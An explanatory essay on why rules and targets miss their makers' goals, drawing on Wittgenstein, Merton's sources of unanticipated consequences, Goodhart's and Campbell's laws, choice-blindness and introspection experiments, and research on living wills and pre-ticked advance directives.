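# Why people struggle to say what they want and to foresee what their rules will do

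## The argument and its two halves

People make rules, set targets and give instructions to bring something about, but others can follow the rule or hit the target without bringing it about. Philosophers, sociologists, economists and lawyers have offered many explanations, most of which concern either goals or effects. A goal is whatever someone wants to bring about, whether or not they can put it into words. The explanation from goals is that people only partly know what they want, and can state only part of what they know. The explanation from effects is that people cannot reliably foresee what a rule will do once others begin to act on it. The two often go together. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for example, thought that legislators suffer from both handicaps.

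An everyday example comes from a story that went round by e-mail in 2007 with a photograph attached. A supervisor at a claims office in Little Rock telephones a Wal-Mart to order a cake for a colleague who is leaving. He asks for "Best Wishes Suzanne" and, underneath that, "We will miss you". The cake arrives with three lines of icing, and the middle one reads "Under Neat That". Snopes' *Cake Inscriptions Gone Wrong* (2007) lists the story as a legend, so the telephone call is hearsay. The photograph is famous, though, and in Smithsonian Magazine's *Q and A with Cake Wrecks Blogger Jen Yates*, Yates recalls starting her blog about botched cakes within hours of receiving it.

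If the story is true, the decorator did what the order said. The supervisor also knew exactly what he wanted, and would have got it by adding one more sentence. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a harder example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone asks a companion to show the children a game. The companion teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first speaker protests that he did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. He need not have. His protest is sincere, even though he had no list of unsuitable games in mind from which he forgot to mention one.

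Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People know their own goals imperfectly.
2. They state imperfectly what they do know of their goals.
3. They foresee imperfectly what their rules and measures will do.
4. So people will satisfy some rules in ways that the makers of those rules reject.

A person can know something well and still be unable to say it, so premises 1 and 2 are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse. Wittgenstein compares knowing the height of Mont Blanc with knowing how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can state it, but many people who would recognise a clarinet could not describe its sound to someone who had never heard one. We would still say they know how it sounds.

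Premise 1 has a different problem. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues that a speaker who cannot say exactly what counts as a game is not ignorant of the boundary, because nobody has drawn one. If someone else drew a sharp boundary, the speaker could not recognise it as the one he had always had in mind. Wittgenstein was writing about concepts, but the point carries over to goals. Someone who objects on learning of the dice may be deciding a question that had never come up. In that case "imperfectly known" is not quite the right phrase, since on some points there was nothing yet to know. This is worse for the rule-maker than ordinary ignorance, because no amount of self-questioning beforehand would have turned up the missing clause.

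A vague instruction can be a good one. "Stand roughly there", said while pointing, works well, and Wittgenstein remarks that an indistinct picture is often exactly what we need. Most cake orders are vague too, and the cakes come out right because the person taking the order knows what cakes are for.

The conclusion needs both halves of the argument. If a rule-maker could state a goal completely, including everything she would mind losing along the way, nobody could satisfy the rule in a way she rejects, however poor her foresight. If her wording were poor but her foresight perfect, she would see the bad result coming and reword the rule. Trouble therefore requires both an incomplete statement and incomplete foresight. Even then, someone has to satisfy the rule in a way she did not foresee and would reject. Given enough rules and enough people, someone will, either by accident, like the cake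 decorator, or because there is something to gain by it.

The four steps above support a weak claim that hardly anyone would deny: people sometimes satisfy a rule in a way that its maker rejects. The strong claim is that this happens so often that stated goals and designed rules deserve little trust. The steps do not establish this, because no premise contains a rate and "imperfectly" covers everything from a trivial slip to near-total blindness. Stories are also a poor guide to the rate, because nobody collects the successes alongside the failures. Snopes, for example, gathered about a dozen cake orders that went wrong, the oldest from 1942.

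The strong claim that rules deserve little trust also leaves open what they are being compared with. If an organisation scraps a rule and relies on an official's judgement instead, she too has imperfect knowledge of her goals and of the effects her decisions will have. Her judgement may still work better than the rule, since she can adjust as cases come up, but the premises do not settle whether it does, so that has to be checked case by case.

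### Merton's five sources of surprise

The classic treatment of the half about effects is a short paper by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1936), *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton wanted to know why people who act with a purpose get results they did not expect. He wrote that clear awareness of an aim may well be unusual and most aims hazy, so he accepts a good part of premise 1 before he discusses foresight.

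Merton's first source of unforeseen consequences is ignorance. Often the knowledge needed for a correct forecast does not exist. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the 1930s because the gases neither burned nor poisoned anyone, and chemists did not work out until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. (This example is not Merton's, since he wrote before that discovery.) Merton also included the results of forces too numerous and tangled for anyone to compute. He recognized that some ignorance is sensible, because finding things out takes time and effort, and people who investigated every consequence before acting would have no time for anything else.

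Error is different because people hold a false belief. They can misjudge the present situation, how it will develop, or which action to choose, or they can carry out the action badly. Merton singled out the assumption that whatever worked before will work again, which people fail to question out of habit. For example, in 1935 Australian sugar scientists released cane toads in Queensland, largely because the toads had a reputation for clearing pests from the cane fields of Puerto Rico. The toads did little to the Queensland beetles they were meant to control, and they spread across the north of the country.

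The third source is what Merton called, in the paper's best-known phrase, the "imperious immediacy of interest". A person wants the immediate result so much that he does not consider any others. Merton's example is Adam Smith's investor, who puts his capital where it will earn him most and thereby raises the income of society, which he never intended. Merton found it ironic that a strong interest in a result, which ought to make people calculate carefully, often biases their calculations.

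Basic values keep a person from looking ahead when he sees an act as his duty, whatever the consequences. Merton took his example from Max Weber's study of the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and consumed little because their faith demanded it. They accumulated wealth as a result, and the wealth weakened the austerity that had produced it.

The last source is the public prediction that changes what it predicts. Forecasting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet, but Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer did influence the masses. Socialist preaching helped to spread trade unions, and collective bargaining slowed the development Marx had predicted.

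More research helps against ignorance and error. It helps much less when an interest or a value keeps someone from considering a result they might easily have foreseen. Better forecasting can make self-altering predictions more of a problem, since people have more reason to act on a forecast they believe.

It is hard to say how well Merton's list has stood up, because sociologists have used it more than they have examined it. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reviewed what later authors did with it. Some accepted it, some extended it or built it into their own schemes, some changed its subject, and some dropped it for another author's classification. They seldom referred to one another's refinements, so little accumulated. Mica's summary of the sources lists complexity separately, while Merton had treated it under ignorance. The five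 sources are best read as places to look when a result surprises someone. Merton did not estimate how often each one operates, or how often purposive action surprises anyone.

Merton ended by denying that his analysis warranted any blanket statement, for or against, about whether social planning can work. One would first have to sort kinds of action and organisation and see which sources of unforeseen consequences affect each. People who cite him for the strong claim are therefore crediting him with something he declined to assert.

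### Unintended, unanticipated, undesirable

Merton's title uses the word "unanticipated", but much of the later literature uses "unintended", often as though the two meant the same. An effect is unintended if it was not part of the action's purpose, and unanticipated if the people who acted did not expect it, so an effect can be either without being the other. The political scientist Frank de Zwart (2015), in *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences*, objected that treating the words as synonyms hides a large and important class of effects that policy-makers foresee and accept but do not aim at.

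Suppose that a town council closes a street to cars so that children can reach their school safely. Its effects might fall out like this:

| | The council expected it | The council did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| **It was a purpose of the closure** | Fewer cars pass the school. | Parents who used to drive begin to walk, which the council wanted but thought very unlikely. |
| **It was not a purpose of the closure** | Traffic grows on the next street, and the council accepts this as the price. | The café on the corner doubles its trade, and ambulances take longer to reach the houses behind it. |

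The top right box is nearly empty in practice. It holds long shots that succeed, and some philosophers would deny that a person can intend what she does not expect. Merton took intended results to be anticipated ones. The confusion does damage in the bottom row, where calling both the diverted traffic and the slow ambulances "unintended consequences" is correct but hides the difference between a trade-off and a surprise. Only the surprise is evidence for premise 3. If the council knew about the traffic and went ahead, its foresight did not fail, and the residents of the next street have a complaint about its priorities.

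Merton insisted that unforeseen results need not be bad. The café's extra trade was as unexpected as the ambulances' delay, but nobody minds it, and Smith's investor is another example of a good result. Merton added that intended results are desirable, relative to the alternatives, at least to the people who intend them, though an outsider may think them dreadful. The number of unexpected effects therefore doesn't show how often rules fail. A rule backfires only when it worsens what it was supposed to improve, which is a much narrower event than having a side effect.

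This sorting depends on knowing what the people who acted wanted and expected at the time, and they are not always reliable witnesses. Merton recalled a horseman who was thrown from his horse and explained that he was simply dismounting. Governments can likewise claim afterwards that they intended whatever a policy did. An official who foresaw a harm and accepted it, on the other hand, has a strong motive to say later that nobody could have known. Documents from before the rule took effect are therefore more reliable evidence than recollections from after it.

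### Two laws about measures

Many modern rules work through numbers. A measure is an observable quantity that stands for a goal that is harder to observe, as exam marks stand for learning. It becomes a target when someone ties rewards, penalties or decisions to it. People often support the strong claim by quoting two "laws" about what happens to measures that become targets.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose original remark, in a 1975 paper, was about British money supply targets. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the auditing of British universities, and her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.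 Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, had already stated the law even more broadly, applying it to "every measure" that becomes a target. Taken literally, that goes beyond the strong claim, and a single target that remained a good measure would refute it.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Goodhart's law makes only the first claim. Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force solves, shows both. Officers corrupt the rate when they wait to record a complaint until they have solved the case. The rate also distorted sentencing, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries.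 The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

Campbell was more guarded than most of the people who now quote him. He offered his law for the United States and described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. He also named an apparent exception, the American cost-of-living index. Governments were already using it to make decisions, yet it seemed to him relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

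## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

Premise 1, that people know their own goals imperfectly, is hard to test directly, because nobody has an independent list of a person's goals to check her answers against. Psychologists have tested something close to it by having people make a choice under controlled conditions, asking them why they made it, and comparing their answers with what actually influenced the choice. If someone cannot say why she preferred one flat to another ten minutes ago, we have less reason to trust her account of what she wants from a flat.

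### Explaining oneself from common theories

The modern dispute began when Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no introspection into the processes behind their judgements and choices. Introspection here means direct access to one's own mental states and processes. Some of their most telling evidence came from unpublished interviews that researchers had held after their own experiments.

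In one experiment that Nisbett had helped to run, volunteers took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. The experimenters first gave some of them a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks produce these symptoms anyway, so anyone who blamed the pill for them should have found the shocks easier to bear. The pill group took four times as much current as the others, but only 3 of its 12 members said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. One typical volunteer guessed that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. When the experimenter explained the theory, volunteers tended to find it interesting and to think it was probably true of other people but not of themselves.

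Insomniacs in another experiment also took dummy pills. Those who expected the pill to make them alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, supposedly because they blamed the pill rather than their worries for their racing hearts. Those who expected it to relax them reported taking 42% longer. The participants attributed the change to exams, room-mates and girlfriends, and insisted they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

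In an older experiment, from 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. After they had struggled for several minutes, he wandered past and set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and made it into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless hint beforehand by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

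Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using common theories about what causes what. A man asked why he bore so much pain looks for something that might harden a person to pain, and remembers the radios. If the real cause is also a plausible one, he will be right, but only as a stranger might be right by guessing. The claim can be tested because an outsider with the same theories should be able to explain a person's choice about as well as that person can.

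Critics soon objected that the two psychologists had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. Without a definition, anything a person does report can be classed as a product of thought rather than part of the process, so no evidence could count against the claim. Critics also faulted the statistics in several experiments by Nisbett and his associates. When they reanalysed one, they found clear signs that people did have access to what had influenced them. Other psychologists argued that what people say aloud while working on a problem is much better evidence than their answers to questions afterwards.

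The pill experiments also have a design problem. The pill's effect is a difference between two groups, but each volunteer could observe only himself. To know that the pill had raised his tolerance, he would have needed to know how much current he would have taken without it. He may also have been right that he never thought about the pill. Nisbett and Wilson answered part of this by pointing out that, whatever the volunteers were thinking, something about the pill made the difference, and hardly any of them mentioned it. This is good evidence that people miss some causes of what they do, but weak evidence that they have no access to the causes at all.

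These experiments also can't show how often people are wrong about ordinary choices, because the experimenters deliberately used causes that nobody would suspect. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause accurately when it is both conspicuous and plausible. For example, someone who turns down a flat because it has no windows will presumably give that as the reason.

### The swapped photographs

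By the 2000s psychologists were citing the article constantly, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that nobody was running a programme of experiments that continued the earlier article's work. They offered as a remedy their own method, choice blindness, which they had introduced a year earlier and which depends on a card trick.

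An experimenter shows a participant photographs of two women's faces and asks which is more attractive. Each photograph has a copy of the other hidden behind it. The participant points to a face, and the experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides one across the table. On some trials he slides over the hidden copy, which shows the face she turned down, while his sleeve covers the photograph left behind. She picks up the card and explains why she chose the face on it.

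Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, showed 15 pairs of faces to each of 120 people and swapped the faces in three of the pairs. Participants immediately reported 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Some had only two seconds to look at each pair, but even those who had unlimited time and saw quite different faces immediately reported no more than 27%. Including swaps reported in later interviews, the total across all groups was at most 26%.

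Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found the explanations for swapped and real choices equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the card in their hand, as when someone who had picked a blonde praised the dark hair of the woman on the card. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman on the card looked solemn.

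Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility, which they called a radical reading, that people also routinely invent explanations for their real choices. The similarity between the two sets of explanations is not enough to establish that. A participant might look at the card and describe what she finds attractive in it, and when the card shows the face she chose, the description may well be true. People could also lose track of a choice and still know the reason for it. Someone could know exactly what she liked about a face but forget, a few seconds later, which of two strangers had it.

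Other laboratories have found similarly low detection rates. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), 32 people in Singapore did the task on a computer and typed their explanations. They reported 27 of 160 swaps at once (16.9%). In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014), 87 German pupils chose between pictures of objects such as classroom chairs, and the researchers swapped the chairs. About 10% of the pupils objected at once. The rate was no higher among those who believed their headmaster would act on their choices.

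In both experiments, many more people mentioned the swap later. In Singapore, 12 of the 32 participants reported a swap during the task, and another 12 did so when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems. More than half of the German pupils reported the swapped chair afterwards. Taya and colleagues warned that some of these late reports could be guesses. They could also come from people who noticed the swap at the time but kept quiet.

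### Failing to notice or failing to say so

As soon as his results came out, Johansson responded to this worry by telling the BPS Research Digest, a news service of the British Psychological Society, that interviews with the participants had confirmed the effect and that they had not simply been afraid to say that something odd was going on. Sauerland and colleagues found that pupils with a strong need for approval, as measured by a questionnaire, were no more likely than the others to fail to report the swap. That counts against the wish for approval as a motive for staying silent, though people have other motives.

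In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that people had noticed a swap, without relying on them to speak up. Pupils widen when people are surprised, so the researchers tracked participants' eyes. They also asked everyone afterwards to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Each person had eight swaps, and the swapped picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before they had to explain it. One experiment used colour photographs and the other black-and-white faces, as many earlier studies had.

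| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 185 of 328 (56%) | 110 of 184 (60%) |
| Swaps picked out afterwards | 277 of 328 (84%) | 80 of 184 (43%) |
| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

In both experiments, pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not the participant said anything at the time. Grassi and colleagues took this to mean that people often notice a swap without saying so. The participants' own accounts support this interpretation. Of the ten people who never reported a swap during the photograph experiment, nine said later that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key.

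For the colour photographs this is strong evidence. People picked out most of the swaps they had let pass, and they wrongly accused only about 3% of the untouched pairs. The memory test is much less help for the faces, which are closer to the original experiment. Participants picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. But they also missed nearly half of the swaps they had reported aloud, so a failure to pick one out shows little about whether they noticed it at the time.

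The pupil evidence comes from small samples. The crucial trials are the swaps that a participant reported neither at the time nor afterwards. The photograph experiment had 16 usable trials of this kind, from 11 people, and the pupil widening on them was not statistically significant. It was significant in the face experiment, which had usable eye data from 21 people overall. Wider pupils also do not prove awareness. Another team had already found them on unreported swaps and attributed them to mental effort by people who had not noticed anything. Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of silent noticing conclusive, which seems fair for colour photographs on a screen but too strong for faces and a card trick. They accept that their results may not fully carry over to card tricks.

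Their interviews weaken the most quoted part of the original result. Of the ten people who never spoke up, eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Someone who knowingly invents a reason to keep an experiment moving can still know her real ones. Participants in both experiments were also more likely to report a swap when they had felt confident about their choice. So the original finding may apply mostly to choices that people hardly care about, and someone drafting a rule usually cares more than that.

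### Weights people report and weights they use

Swapping photographs tests whether people keep track of what they chose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know how much each consideration counted in their choices, which is closer to knowing a goal.

The researchers recruited Americans online and gave each of them 100 choices between two options, with a table describing both options by the same nine attributes. In two studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before choosing. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reported weights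 with the weights that best accounted for the 100 choices.

Suppose that flats differ in only four ways and get a score from 0 to 1 for each. Flat A scores 0.9 for size, 0.2 for its kitchen, 0.5 for light and 0.4 for quiet. Flat B scores 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. A flat's value to a person is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight she puts on that attribute. If her weights are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, flat A is worth 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.99 and flat B is worth 0.85, so she takes A. If they are 0.5, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, she takes B, by 0.99 to 0.76. Each choice therefore makes some sets of weights more likely and others less so, and after 100 choices a computer can find the set that fits best.

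Suppose the computer finds that 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 fit best. Here are two reports that she might give:

| | Size | Kitchen | Light | Quiet | Correlation with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights fitted to her choices** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| **She says size mattered most** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| **She says the kitchen mattered most** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.44 |

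A correlation of 1 would mean that her reported weights rise and fall exactly in step with the fitted ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation. The report that scores 0.88 is good but imperfect. It gives the kitchen more weight than quiet, whereas the weights fitted to her choices put quiet slightly ahead. That error matters when two flats score closely. Anyone who used this report to choose a flat for her would pick B, which scores 0.91 to A's 0.90, but she chose A.

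Morris and colleagues calculated this correlation for each person. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. They had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Only three of the 147 predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher number. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

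Part of this success was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could score a perfect 1 just by naming it. Without people who relied on one attribute, the averages fall to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, which is still well above what the decision scientists expected for homes.

People knew less about their method than about their weights. The researchers described three common shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or counting the attributes on which each option is better, and asked participants which ones they had used. Between 35% and 47% answered correctly about all three, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The decision scientists had predicted 36% for homes, which was almost exactly right.

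These results are still consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's view, which allowed that people often explain themselves correctly from common theories, such as that size matters in a home. To test whether such theories were enough, Morris and colleagues recruited 421 more people as observers. (The published total of 1,144 participants includes these observers and the 723 people who made choices of their own.) Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and estimated that person's weights, and the researchers paid more for better estimates. The choosers got no such bonus but still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films.

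So an outsider with the same theories and the same record of choices did less well than the choosers, contrary to what the 1977 claim implies. Direct introspection is the obvious explanation, but the choosers might have used other private knowledge. A woman may know from experience that she hates small rooms and infer that size must have counted. Morris and colleagues doubt that such inferences account for the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights, but they do not claim to have ruled this out.

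Individuals' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance. Neither the traits that the researchers measured nor questionnaires about how much insight people believe they have into themselves predicted who would do well. For anyone who relies on other people's accounts of what they want, a confident account may therefore be no better than a hesitant one.

The conditions also favoured accuracy. The table named every attribute, the choices were simple and repetitive, and little depended on them. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. People choosing a colleague or a tenant, by contrast, may have motives they would rather not know about or admit.

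A study of school choice looks much less encouraging at first. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose 14 times among three imaginary high schools, which differed in attributes such as graduation rate and test results, and then to say what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights fitted to people's choices ranged from 0.47 to 0.54 across their studies. The highest average, 0.54, came from parents of teenagers, who did not do significantly better than a general sample. Simulated choosers who followed the stated weights perfectly had correlations between 0.69 and 0.79, so imprecise measurement explains only part of the shortfall.

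The 0.54 for schools and the 0.80 for homes measure different things, so they don't show that people understand their taste in homes better than their taste in schools. Morris and colleagues correlated one person's weights across nine attributes, which tests whether the things she says matter most to her really do. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated across people, one attribute at a time, which tests whether parents who claim to care more than other parents about graduation rates really do care more. A whole group could accurately say that they put graduation rates first and class trips last, and still be poor at judging whether they care about graduation rates more than their neighbours do. Fourteen choices also give a much rougher estimate of anyone's weights than a hundred.

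Cash and Oppenheimer also worked out which school each person would have picked by her stated weights and which by the weights fitted to her choices. The two differed in 16% to 21% of choices, so an agent who chose schools by the parents' stated weights would agree with their fitted weights about four times in five. Cash and Oppenheimer see a serious problem for policies that rely on parents to know what they value, and they may be right. But they, like Morris and colleagues, measure reports against choices, and choices can be mistaken too. A mother who says that safety matters most and then picks the school with the best test results may have misjudged her own priorities, or she may have known them and been distracted by a large number in the table.

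### Weighing a list and writing one

Together, these experiments make the pessimistic version of premise 1 hard to defend. People miss some influences on their choices, especially ones nobody would suspect, and they sometimes justify a choice they never made. But when the considerations are easy to see, most people can say fairly well how much each one counted, and better than a well-informed outsider can.

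Unlike the participants in this experiment, someone who writes a rule has to think of the considerations herself. Morris and colleagues listed all nine attributes in a table, so a participant could give one of them the wrong weight but could not forget it. Participants also did not have to predict how they would feel after a year in the house, or form a preference about something they had never thought about. The man in Wittgenstein's example who asks someone to teach the children a game could probably have said quite accurately why he preferred draughts to dominoes, but that would not have helped him think to rule out dice.

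A full list of what people care about can also be long. Cash and Oppenheimer's pilot studies found 79 attributes that parents look for in a school, but their surveys had room for seven or eight. In the experiment on homes and films, Morris and colleagues did ask participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen before showing them the attributes again, but they left those answers out of their analysis.

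## Living wills: stating in advance what one will want

Anyone who writes a living will has to predict what she will want later, unlike the participants in the experiments on choice. In a living will, a person states which medical treatments she would want or refuse if she became unable to decide for herself. A living will is one kind of advance directive. The other main kind, a durable power of attorney for health care, names someone to decide for her.

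Many patients become unable to make the decisions that living wills are meant to cover. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves. Doctors are supposed to follow an advance directive if there is one. Otherwise a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes, the surrogate chooses whatever seems best for her.

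A useful living will has to specify both the treatments and the circumstances in which the patient would want or refuse them. This is hard to do. In *Beyond Advance Directives*, Tulsky describes a 55-year-old man whose scans suggested pancreatic cancer. He did not want to be "hooked up to machines" for a prolonged period, but he would not commit to an order against resuscitation until tests had confirmed the cancer. His wishes are reasonable, but a doctor would need to know how long "prolonged" is, and whether he would accept a machine if it gave him a fair chance of going home.

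Two court cases did much to raise American hopes for living wills. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court cleared the way for Karen Ann Quinlan's father to have her respirator removed. In 1990 the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of Nancy Cruzan's own wishes before her parents could stop her tube feeding. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, credit the cases with helping to secure patients' right to refuse such treatment in advance. A signed document is an obvious way to supply the evidence Missouri required. Later in 1990 Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals and other institutions that take Medicare or Medicaid money to tell patients about advance directives and ask whether they have one. Supporters hoped that people who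 knew they could write down their wishes would do so, and that doctors would then follow them.

### Five conditions

In *Enough* (2004), the psychologist Angela Fagerlin and the law professor Carl Schneider argued that living wills can work as a policy only if five things happen. People must complete one, know what treatment they will want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider thought that the policy had failed and that Congress should repeal the Act.

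If each condition held for four in five patients, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third of patients (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That figure makes living wills look worse than they are, because when a living will fails, relatives and doctors may still guess correctly what treatment the patient wanted. Living wills should be judged by how much more often patients get what they want with one than without one.

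Fagerlin and Schneider put the share of Americans with a living will at roughly 18% and found that the Act had done little to raise it. This part of their case is out of date. KFF Health News' *Living Wills Often Ignored* gives 36% from a 2004 survey. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) looked for seriously ill patients in Philadelphia who had no advance directive, and turned away 391 of 704 because they already had one.

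Fagerlin and Schneider also report that in two large American studies, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own preferences followed. These patients want people they trust to decide, and detailed instructions in a living will could get in the way of that.

### Whether wishes last

A living will helps only if people's wishes when it takes effect match those they had when they signed it. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that followed people's wishes over time. Only 24 had usable figures, and in 17 of those more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. Seriously ill people generally changed their answers less than older people without serious illnesses, which is mildly encouraging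 because seriously ill people are the most likely to need a living will soon.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and came to a gloomier conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their wishes. But the review counted a patient as unstable if she changed even once, while some of the earlier studies counted the share of answers that stayed the same. If ten patients each answer questions about five treatments on two occasions, and each changes one answer, then 80% of the answers are stable but 100% of the patients are unstable. The review also found more change in studies that asked more often, as one would expect from its definition.

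Some wishes about care are more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important six goals were to them. At least 80% gave stable answers about five of the goals, which included comfort, independence and staying out of hospital. Only 61% gave stable answers about extending life, the goal that decisions about life support depend on most.

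Part of the trouble is that people mispredict their own feelings. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call one result "miswanting", which means wanting something that will not please you as you expect, or dreading something that will turn out bearable. In a study they ran with colleagues, academics overestimated how unhappy they would be in the years after being refused tenure. People who imagine a bad event tend to think about the event itself and forget everything else that will be going on in their lives. They also overlook how well they cope with misfortune.

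A healthy person who imagines life in a wheelchair may picture what she could no longer do and leave out the friends, meals and television that would fill most of her days. Fagerlin and Schneider report that healthy people may say they would rather die than be disabled, and that patients who do become disabled often reject that view. They quote the writer Wilfrid Sheed, who found that with cancer he kept accepting less, until he was amazed "at how little you're willing to settle for".

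This kind of adaptation cannot explain every change, since a patient in a permanent coma does not adapt to anything. Wishes also move in the other direction. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, people wanted less life-sustaining treatment after a stay in hospital, but their wishes returned almost to the original level three to six months later. Someone who signed a living will in the week she came home might therefore have recorded a temporarily low desire for treatment. Some changes are also sensible responses to news about one's illness, and they do not show that the earlier wish was mistaken.

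### The pre-ticked box

Halpern and colleagues tested whether seriously ill patients had a wish at all, rather than whether it later changed. They gave 132 patients with incurable lung and chest diseases one of three versions of a real, legally valid advance directive. One version already had a tick beside care aimed at relieving pain and suffering, another had a tick beside care aimed at extending life, and the third had no tick. The researchers showed patients how to cross out the ticked option and initial a different one.

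Ninety-four patients returned forms that the researchers could use. A larger trial by the same method, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), drew patients from 20 clinics and got 264 valid forms back. These are the shares who chose comfort:

| | 2013 (94 forms) | 2020 (264 forms) |
|---|---|---|
| **Comfort already ticked** | 77% | 63.5% |
| **Nothing ticked** | 61% | 49.5% |
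| **Life extension already ticked** | 43% | 37.5% |

Pre-ticked options also affected Chinese cancer patients' choices in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*. Among patients whose form had life extension already ticked, 66% chose it, compared with 37% of those whose form left it unticked.

Halpern and colleagues concluded that many patients have no deep-seated preference about care at the end of life. They suggest that patients construct one while answering a question about it, so the way the question is put helps to shape the preference. People are especially likely to do this with choices that they make rarely and cannot learn from, such as those about end-of-life care.

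The table gives a rough idea of how many patients this describes. If a tick never pushes anyone towards the other option, then in the 2013 experiment 43% of patients would have chosen comfort whichever box was ticked, 23% would not have chosen it either way, and the remaining 34% would have gone along with the tick. In the 2020 trial, 26% would have gone along with it.

That is probably a minimum, because a tick is only one way to influence an answer. In a study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 201 elderly people considered three descriptions of the same treatment. They accepted it 12% of the time when the description was negative, 18% when it used the wording of an existing advance directive, and 30% when it was positive. More than three-quarters changed their minds at least once.

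The Philadelphia patients were content with their choices. After they returned the forms, a researcher phoned them, explained the purpose of the ticks, read back their choices and offered to change them. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice. The patients may have been happy to accept guidance on something they had no strong view about. Another possible explanation is that people tend to stand by a document they have signed in front of witnesses, much as the participants in the photograph experiments defended faces they had not chosen.

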